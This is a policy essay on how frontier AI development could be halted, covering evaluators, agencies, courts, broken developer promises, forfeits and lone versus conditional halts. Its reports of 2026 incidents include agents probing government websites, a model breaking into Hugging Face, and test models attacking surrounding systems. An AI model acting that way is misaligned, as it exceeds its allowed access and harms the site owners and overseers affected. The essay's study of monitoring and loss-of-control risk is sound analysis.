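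The comparison with Enron is only partly fair. Andersen earned tens of millions of dollars a year from Enron, whereas METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold, which a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. Still, Karpf's concern about future jobs applies to unpaid evaluators too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols, which could help if long enough.

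Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but Karpf notes that banks admit examiners because the law requires it and the government can impose large fines. Even with that power, US bank examiners often saw trouble years before a failure and took no enforcement action. Evaluators without such power would probably find it harder to stop a reluctant company, so they should report directly to a body that can order a halt.

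### A government agency

In a passage from his November essay quoted by Lifland, Amodei writes that the government should be able to block commercial releases, internal use and frontier training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, though he sees "many huge problems" with it.

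For an agency to enforce a risk allowance, the law would have to add to Amodei's standard by making exhaustion of the allowance a separate ground for a halt. Otherwise, a company could argue that its next training run adds only a 0.01% risk and is therefore acceptable, however much risk society has already taken. The law should also include the FDA's rule on missing information, so that a developer can't keep operating by refusing to share its data.

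The June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 shows why procedure matters. Under rules like the FDA's, the government would have had to explain its reasons in writing, and Anthropic would have known what to fix and when to expect an answer.

An appeal shouldn't suspend the halt. In the worked example, frontier work adds 0.05% a month, so a developer that kept working through a 30-day appeal would use up the rest of the allowance. A needless 30-day halt would delay the developer's next model by about a month. That could ruin a small developer, so the agency might compensate developers it halts by mistake.

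### Courts

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, the insurance news site Claims Journal reported. The complaint cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

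Courts have some advantages over an agency. They can act when a government won't, and they can order a company to hand over documents that it wouldn't show a voluntary evaluator. Judges also don't depend on AI companies for their next job, and both sides can challenge the evidence.

But courts are poorly placed to track a running total of risk. They can act only when somebody sues under an existing law. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court has let organisations meet that test by showing they diverted resources to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to proceed. They would then have to persuade a judge to stop an industry over a harm that hasn't happened and that experts rate anywhere from negligible to overwhelming. Even if they won, an injunction would bind only the companies in the case.

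Courts seem better suited to reviewing an agency's decisions than to making them. If the law requires the agency to order a halt once the total reaches the limit, a judge only has to decide whether assessors have reported a total that high, which is much easier than deciding whether AI is too dangerous. The law could also let members of the public sue if the agency fails to act, as several US environmental laws do.

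### Regulatory capture and political abuse

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that a leading company is asking for rules that it can easily meet and its rivals can't. Karpf makes a similar complaint, though he wants stronger regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and would let the industry design its own oversight. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already be much more aggressive.

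Regulatory capture is a real danger for some of these rules. Mandatory testing and audits cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require. A power to halt, by contrast, would most restrict the companies closest to the frontier. A company with the best model gains little from an agency that can forbid the better one it plans. It would gain if the agency froze its rivals at a lower level, so the details of the law matter more than who proposed it.

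The agency could also come to serve the companies it regulates, whoever wrote the rules. Its staff will need expertise found mainly in those companies, and staff hired from them may expect to return. Public funding would address part of Karpf's objection. The government could charge every frontier developer a fee, use the money to pay evaluators competitive salaries, and bar them for several years from joining any company they have inspected. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators, including their funding and independence, by 15 December.

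The power to halt could also be abused for political ends. A president could halt a company that criticised the government and leave a friendlier one alone, or refuse to halt a project that the military wanted. Making the assessors' published total the trigger would limit both kinds of abuse, because every developer that shares the allowance would face the halt at the same time. It could also help to give the power to career officials. The FDA (2018) lets the directors of its review divisions, who normally fit that description, impose and lift clinical holds. Politicians can still put pressure on them, but they would have to contend with a written record of the directors' technical reasons.

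### Dividing the power

A society can reduce its dependence on any one decision-maker by letting more than one body start a halt. Suppose an agency and a panel of embedded evaluators each have a 70% chance of recognising that the allowance has run out, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when it hasn't. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how the rule combines their powers:

| Who can start a halt | Chance of missing exhaustion | Chance of a false alarm |
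| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency alone | 30% | 5% |
| Either body | 9% | 9.75% |
| Only both together | 51% | 0.25% |

If a missed halt is much worse than a needless one, it is best to let either the panel or the agency order a halt on its own. This helps less if both rely on the same redacted evidence from the company, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. The panel therefore needs its own access to the evidence and a legal right to send unredacted findings to the agency.

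Giving private evaluators a legal veto would also raise problems, since nobody elected them. Their power could be limited to a 30-day halt, which would end unless the agency confirmed it in writing. The company could appeal to a court at any time. Once assessors had declared the allowance exhausted, the halt would continue until both the agency and the panel agreed that the company had met the restart condition, so the company could not resume by persuading only one of them.

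## Whether a developer will keep a promise to stop

No US agency has clear authority to halt frontier training, so for now a halt depends mainly on developers keeping their promises. Since 2023, several have promised to stop under certain conditions. A developer may break even a sincere promise, because a halt looks much less burdensome when it is a remote possibility than when it is about to begin.

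### Why sincere promises fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best to announce today but won't be the best to follow when the time comes. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But people expect that once enough houses are standing, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build anyway. The government then builds the dams, even though its goals haven't changed and it has learned nothing new.

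A developer can end up in the same position. Suppose it promises to halt frontier work for six months if the risk allowance runs out, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the allowance will run out. The promise is immediately worth $3 billion to the company, because it attracts customers and staff and makes regulators more lenient. A halt would cost $1 billion a month in lost profit, or $6 billion over the six months. Breaking the promise would cost $2 billion in lost trust.

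| What happens | Expected value of the promise to the developer |
| --- | --- |
| People believe the promise, and the developer would keep it | $3 billion − 20% × $6 billion = $1.8 billion |
| People believe it, but the developer would break it | $3 billion − 20% × $2 billion = $2.6 billion |
| Nobody believes it | Nothing |

The promise is worth making even if the developer has to keep it. But by the time the allowance runs out, the developer already has the $3 billion the promise earned. Halting would now cost it $6 billion and breaking the promise would cost $2 billion in lost trust, so it carries on working. Anyone who foresees this won't believe the promise, and the developer will get nothing for making it. The developer would be better off if it could raise the cost of breaking the promise above $6 billion, because people would then believe it.

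With these figures, the developer would keep a promise to halt for two months or less. In a six-month halt, the temptation to restart is strongest at the beginning, and after four months, finishing the halt costs no more than breaking the promise. The temptation doesn't ease like this in a halt without an end date. It also grows with profit. If monthly profit tripled after the promise was made, the developer would complete a halt only if it lasted no more than about 20 days.

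### What companies have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the twelve policies would score 54%, so most could promise much more without inventing anything. The scores cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

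Companies usually promise only that they "may consider" a pause, so a company can consider one, reject it and still have kept its promise. All twelve companies assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues note that an explicit limit would make it easier to see when a company had weakened its standards.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, was firmer. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. A model reached that threshold if it would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a listed catastrophic scenario. Because of the word "uniquely", a model would no longer meet the threshold once a rival's model offered the same help. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards fall across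 the industry.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

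The commitment seems to have had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for those safeguards so that they no longer had to protect against some employees who might try to steal the model, as Ryan Greenblatt pointed out at the time. A company that promises to stop unless its safeguards are adequate can therefore keep its promise by weakening the standard they have to meet.

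Anthropic rolled back its pause commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development, which depends partly on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

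The trouble with testing was a real discovery, and a sensible company changes rules that it learns don't work. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and its drafters evidently thought about them, because they wrote an exception for the most reckless. They didn't make ordinary competition a reason to abandon a pause. By 2026 a pause was closer and would have hurt the company far more, which is when Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts that a promise will be broken.

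In Anthropic's defence, it dropped the commitment openly, and regulators are better off knowing that a company won't stop than relying on a promise it would break. But the change still harmed some of the people who joined the company. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice. Some of these people presumably joined because of the pause commitment, and they had already done work for Anthropic when it withdrew the promise.

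### OpenAI's promise and its first test

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if safeguards kept the risk below the highest level, Critical. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The 2025 version also added a provision under which OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. The provision could shorten a halt, since a halt ends when the safeguards meet the requirements. Outsiders can check the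 public announcement more easily than the other conditions.

The halt clause was first tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as having committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but it did not stop all work on the model.

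OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. So when OpenAI formally declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, it had already prepared the safeguards it needed to continue work.

This probably satisfied the wording of the framework, and the safeguards were more than a formality. In tests designed to draw models into attacking surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, an older model without its usual safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for the older model. But OpenAI chose the safeguards, tested them and decided itself that they had passed. It hadn't published a pass mark beforehand,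 so nobody outside the company could say whether 91.5% was enough.

OpenAI was also changing the rules at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered most of the framework out of date. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, but the company says the team remains.

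### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some frontier work in 2026:

| Halt and trigger | What stopped | Length | What allowed a restart | Did an earlier rule require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer: the Hugging Face incident, then signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements | Partly, for Astra |
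| OpenAI, September: a research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models | 11 days | Tighter security and no internet access during frontier training | No specific rule |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in alignment tests | Its release, planned for October | Permanent, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | A model that met the company's standard | An internal release standard |
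| Anthropic, November: no specific incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | A planned start in January, after work on security and alignment | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period: a new frontier model is ready | Using the model to improve later ones | 14 days | The end of the 14 days | This is itself a new voluntary rule |

These halts are evidence that developers can stop. Before August, people could reasonably doubt that a leading company would interrupt its most important training runs for safety, and Fortune reports that OpenAI had never done so before. The halts are much weaker evidence that developers will keep a promise that requires sacrifice, because only the Astra pause was closely related to a published halting rule.

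The pauses were also narrow. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold. Anthropic's delay covers pretraining but not the rest of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its existing models remain available.

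All the pauses in training and the waiting period were shorter than two months, the longest halt the developer in the invented example would accept. That fits the theory of time inconsistency, though the real companies' costs are unknown. OpenAI's two completed pauses lasted 25 days in total. In the worked example, where frontier work adds 0.05% of risk a month, stopping all of it for 25 days would avoid about 0.04%. A halt after an allowance runs out could last for years.

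### What the halts cost

As far as outsiders can see, the companies have not lost much so far. The clearest figure is for OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token during training and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds roughly 20% to the compute needed. On the same number of chips, a ten-week run would take two weeks longer, which is as much time as OpenAI lost to the pause.

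According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has said that pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, but OpenAI still released Astra in September.

Anthropic announced its delay at an expensive moment, 11 days after it joined the stock market on 19 November and raised $81 billion (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, gives both dates). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that push the frontier forward. Moving those staff may slow Anthropic more than the late start does, since the AI Futures Project expects the late start alone to delay dangerous capabilities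 by only a few days.

The 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law, which shows how much less a company will do alone. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei acknowledged the gap.

### Triggers a developer can't reinterpret

A developer's promise to stop is harder to evade if people outside the company can tell when it applies. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Engineers could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI could instead name the systems in advance, have outsiders choose the tests, and state how many successes would trigger a halt.

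Altman recently promised that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but his promise has no trigger. Someone has to specify what evidence would show that humanity was losing control, and by then the company may be months from finishing its most valuable product.

A company could avoid the need for a trigger by making a halt the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Altman similarly told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an extremely strong case for human control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026). Under such a rule, training would stop if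 managers did nothing, whereas under a halt clause it would continue. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and a company that approves its own documents will find it easy to approve them under pressure.

A cumulative allowance can be a better trigger than either, because an outside assessor publishes the total. The developer can still dispute the estimate, but it can't decide for itself what the promise meant.

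### Checking that work has stopped

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's September pause mainly from OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the company decided to halt training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several summer incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

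Even if OpenAI is honest, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has kept a promise to stop. Had the company promised a 30-day halt, the public could not have known in early October that it had restarted too soon. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An inspector couldn't check that condition because it depends on the company's own confidence. The measure OpenAI eventually took was much easier to verify. It barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

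An evaluator would have to confirm that the trigger had occurred, that the restricted work had stopped, and that the restart condition had been met before work resumed. Idle chips are good evidence of a full stop, but a company that pauses one kind of training will usually move its chips to another, so the evaluator needs the job records that compute audits would collect. Outsiders can sometimes detect a trigger too. For example, Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

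Verifying a promise to stop after a dangerous incident also depends on the company noticing the incident. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The promise should therefore also require a halt when monitoring fails.

The New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Yet audits would make a developer's promises more credible, so a developer that wants to be believed has a selfish reason to support them.

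### Putting money at stake

A developer could deposit money with an independent trustee, who could collect it as soon as the developer broke a promise to halt work. In the invented example, breaking the promise already costs the developer $2 billion in lost trust, so a forfeit of just over $4 billion, about 5% of what Anthropic raised in November, would make a six-month halt cheaper than continuing.

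A single forfeit, however, gives the developer no further reason to stop once it has lost the money, so the forfeit becomes a fee for permission to continue. It would be better to charge for each month of forbidden work, at a rate above the monthly profit from that work. If the developer gains $1 billion a month by continuing, a monthly charge of $1.2 billion would make every additional month a loss. The rate should rise with the company's revenue, otherwise a charge set in 2026 will be too small to deter the developer by 2028.

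The trustee shouldn't be able to keep forfeited money, since it would then profit from finding a breach. If a company expected to lose the lead in a market worth trillions during a long halt, no realistic forfeit would be large enough to make it keep its promise. Forfeits are therefore most useful for halts of a few months.

The risk of losing staff can also discourage a developer from breaking its promise. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with his warning about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. If a developer broke a clear promise to halt, many more might leave. But employees often own shares in their company, so they would lose money from a halt too.

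### Turning a promise into a legal duty

California's SB-53 gives company promises some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million. In the invented example, the developer would earn back the maximum fine in about 43 minutes of work. Stelling and colleagues add that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

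If companies still wrote their own frameworks, a larger fine would give them a reason to weaken their promises. The company with the clearest commitment to halt would face the greatest legal risk, so its lawyers would advise it to promise only to consider a pause, which would carry almost no risk. A law that punishes broken promises therefore also has to set a minimum for what companies must promise.

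The legislation that Amodei outlined moves towards this, since it would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. If the law required the halt, a company couldn't remove the duty by revising its policy, and it would matter little whether its directors meant what they said.

Legislators can be time-inconsistent too, and Kydland and Prescott were writing about governments. A government that passed a halting rule in a calm year might repeal it when the halt threatened jobs, tax revenue and a stock market that depends heavily on AI. A statute is still a stronger commitment than a company policy, because repealing it requires a public vote.

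### Making the promise hard to amend

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker breaks one, and a slow process for changing them. They suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years. The delay works because a policymaker who can't change the rule in time for the present crisis has little to gain from changing it.

A developer could adopt the same restriction. For example, amendments that weaken its halt clause could take effect after 12 months, and stricter rules immediately. Under that rule, Anthropic's rollback in February 2026 would leave its original pause commitment in force until February 2027. When METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, the company would have had to explain why its safety procedures were still keeping up. OpenAI also could not have used a framework rewritten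 in August to judge Astra in September.

A developer's directors could repeal a restriction they had imposed themselves, so someone else must be able to enforce it. The developer could write it into contracts with major customers or into a binding agreement with a state attorney general, as OpenAI did with its safety committee's powers. The developer should also publish every change and the reasons for it. Stelling and colleagues found that without such a record, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

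A rule that nobody can change quickly may also lock in a mistake. If researchers discover that a threshold is far too strict, 12 months of needless delay would be expensive, and patients could wait longer for an AI-designed drug. An outside body could have the power to approve an urgent change sooner. It should expect the developer to claim an emergency just as the halt is due, most likely by arguing that a less careful rival is about to take the lead.

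## Stopping alone or only if rivals stop

When one developer halts because the allowance has run out, its rivals may carry on. If they respond by working faster or taking more risks, the halt could raise total risk.

### When a lone halt lowers total risk

A lone halt lowers total risk if:

risk the halt removes > risk that rivals add in response

Suppose companies A and B are the only frontier developers, and each adds 0.05% a month:

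| What happens | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total monthly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both continue | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| A stops and B speeds up a little | 0% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| A stops and B speeds up a lot | 0% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

A's halt backfires only if B more than doubles its own risk. When there are more developers, a smaller increase by each of the others is enough to make a lone halt backfire. If five companies each add 0.02% a month and one stops, total risk rises once the other four increase theirs by more than a quarter. A halt is therefore less likely to backfire when the company or country that stops accounts for most of the risk.

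If A stops alone, B might win A's customers, investors and staff, and use them to move faster. B might also slow down, either because no competitor is close behind or because it had relied on copying A. In Gan's model, a risk ceiling on the leading country raises the global chance of catastrophe, but the model assumes that the follower races ahead regardless.

The effect also depends on what A does after the halt. If A stops for a year and B's risk rises to 0.06% a month, total risk over the year is 0.48 percentage points lower. But if A then takes shortcuts to catch up and adds 0.09% a month for a year, it cancels that gain, even if B has gone back to 0.05%.

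### Two kinds of race

A halt that lowers total risk may still look like a bad choice to the side that halts. The table below scores the outcomes for one side from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) in two standard games. The rival ranks its own outcomes the same way.

| Your choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Stop | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Stop | 4 | 3 |
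| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | Race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both sides race and score 2, though they would have scored 3 by both stopping. In the assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other will, and races only because it fears being left behind.

If p is the probability that the rival will stop, stopping is the better choice in the assurance game when:

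4p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 50%. If being left behind scored −7 instead of 1, a side would have to be more than 90% sure that its rival would stop before stopping itself.

Whether people think they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who expects a race to end in loss of control has little reason to want to win it, but someone who thinks the danger is small and the lead decisive would rather race while the rival stops. Inspections can solve an assurance game by raising p. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty, such as losing access to chips, that makes racing ahead of a stopped rival worse than stopping too.

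In both games, a side does worst if it stops while its rival races. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. That conclusion is too strong for a side that cares mainly about total risk. If A's halt cuts total risk from 0.10% to 0.06%, A may think stopping is worthwhile even though B takes the lead.

### The case for stopping first

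A halt is a costly signal. A company that gives up months of profit is more likely to be serious about stopping than one that only says it would stop if others did. In an assurance game, where each company prefers to stop if the others do, that could make a rival confident enough to follow. The signal is weaker between countries, because China can infer little from one American company's halt about what other American companies will do.

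Stopping first also leaves rivals with less to copy. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn so much from them. This makes it less likely that a US halt would fail the lone-halt condition, at least until Chinese developers catch up and no longer need to copy American models.

A company that acts alone can also set a precedent. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access in September, without waiting for other companies, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But OpenAI's arrangements were narrower than Anthropic's, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than halting. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short and too narrow to show how rivals would respond to a long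 halt.

A government that acted first would probably have some public support. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The question didn't cover whether the United States should slow down if China kept going, so support for a lone halt could be much lower.

### The case for conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop only if named rivals stop too. A company that makes one keeps its competitive position if its rivals refuse. The commitment also puts pressure on those rivals, because they can no longer use the company's unwillingness to stop as an excuse. ABC News notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation.

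If two rivals, A and B, each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep racing forever without breaking a promise. The commitment should therefore depend on signatures and a shared trigger, not on who stops first. For example, A and B could agree to halt on the day assessors declare the allowance exhausted, provided both have signed by then. A shared allowance suits this arrangement because it runs out for everyone on the same day.

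Requiring too many signatures can also prevent a halt. Suppose five developers each have an 80% chance of signing, independently of the others. There is a 33% chance that all five sign and a 74% chance that at least four do. If all five pose equal risk, a lone holdout would have to increase its risk more than fivefold to outweigh the effect of the other four stopping, so waiting for its signature would make sense only if it were exceptionally reckless.

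A developer can also combine the two approaches by stopping alone for a short time and staying stopped only if others join. Suppose A and B each create a risk of 0.05% a month, and B raises its risk to 0.12% a month while A halts for two months. If B refuses to join and both then return to 0.05%, total risk over the year is 1.24%, compared with 1.20% if A had never halted. If B joins after the two months and both stay stopped, the total is 0.24%. The halt therefore adds 0.04 points of risk if it fails and cuts 0.96 if it works, so it lowers expected risk if it has more than a 4% chance of bringing B in. The figures are invented, but a short lone halt can be worth trying even when it will probably fail. A would have to publish the end date at the start, or its return to work would look like a broken promise.

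### Three proposals for acting together

A treaty, a scenario and an open letter all propose some form of joint action, but they ask for very different things:

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Trigger | What it would stop or slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | At least the United States and China | AI comes too close to escaping human control | Potentially unsafe training |
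| Plan A | The United States and China | None beyond the deal itself | The race to superintelligence |
| Employees' open letter | The US government | None | Nothing until the tools for pacing exist |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. Countries would sign in advance and halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once government AI safety institutes decided that AI had come too close to loss of control. Specialised systems could continue, and so could more general ones if the developer showed a regulator that its model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year.

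The exception for general systems sets a demanding standard. In the two-company example, each developer adds about 0.6% a year, which is 300 times the treaty's figure of 0.002%. Nobody can yet demonstrate a risk that low, so the exception would probably allow very little. The standard also limits each model's yearly risk rather than the total, so a hundred models at the limit would together use up a 1% allowance in five years.

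The treaty appeals to countries mainly because they can sign it without giving up anything immediately, but they can then race until they are close to the danger. By then the leader has the most to lose by stopping, and the safety institutes may disagree about whether the trigger has been met. Running out of the risk allowance could trigger a stop earlier, because it depends on accumulated risk rather than on whether AI is already close to escaping control.

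The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A through a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In the post announcing the scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put the arrival of superintelligence at 2030 if the two governments don't intervene. They recommend the plan but do not forecast that governments will adopt it.

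Under Plan A, all AI research becomes public. Governments can then see what companies are doing and enforce limits, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that a country that cheated would risk losing its data centres. Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A lets several companies keep scaling up slowly towards superintelligence.

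Publishing all research makes a secret race harder, but it also gives dangerous methods to anyone outside the deal. It could shrink the leader's advantage to almost nothing, which removes one reason to race but makes the United States less likely to sign. A reader commenting on the announcement objects that the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do. The reader also doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies, and thinks it might take them over instead.

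The July 2026 employee letter asks for much less, only that the US support international work on pacing tools. Its signatories don't promise to stop work, and the letter sets no condition under which their employers would have to. But it addresses an obstacle to both treaties and conditional promises, which won't be credible until countries and companies can check each other's compliance.

ABC News reports that Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, although he argues that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers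 but left each side with a deterrent. A joint halt would go further than any of these agreements.

### What companies and governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) It calls for four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

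- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. It doesn't commit anyone to slow down or stop. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

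The accord could still help with a later halt. Its auditors could confirm that a company had stopped, and companies could use its regular meetings to negotiate conditional commitments. Antitrust law might make companies wary of agreeing to hold back products, so they would probably want the government's approval first. No Chinese company signed the accord, and it has no penalty for a signatory that breaks it.

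During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that same month, the United States and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a later speech that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

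Neither step limits what either country can build. Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would be more useful for a halting rule if both governments agreed to reply by a fixed date to certain alerts, such as a declaration that an allowance had run out.

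The November summit in Shenzhen added one substantive point. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers how the two militaries use AI, not how fast companies develop it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

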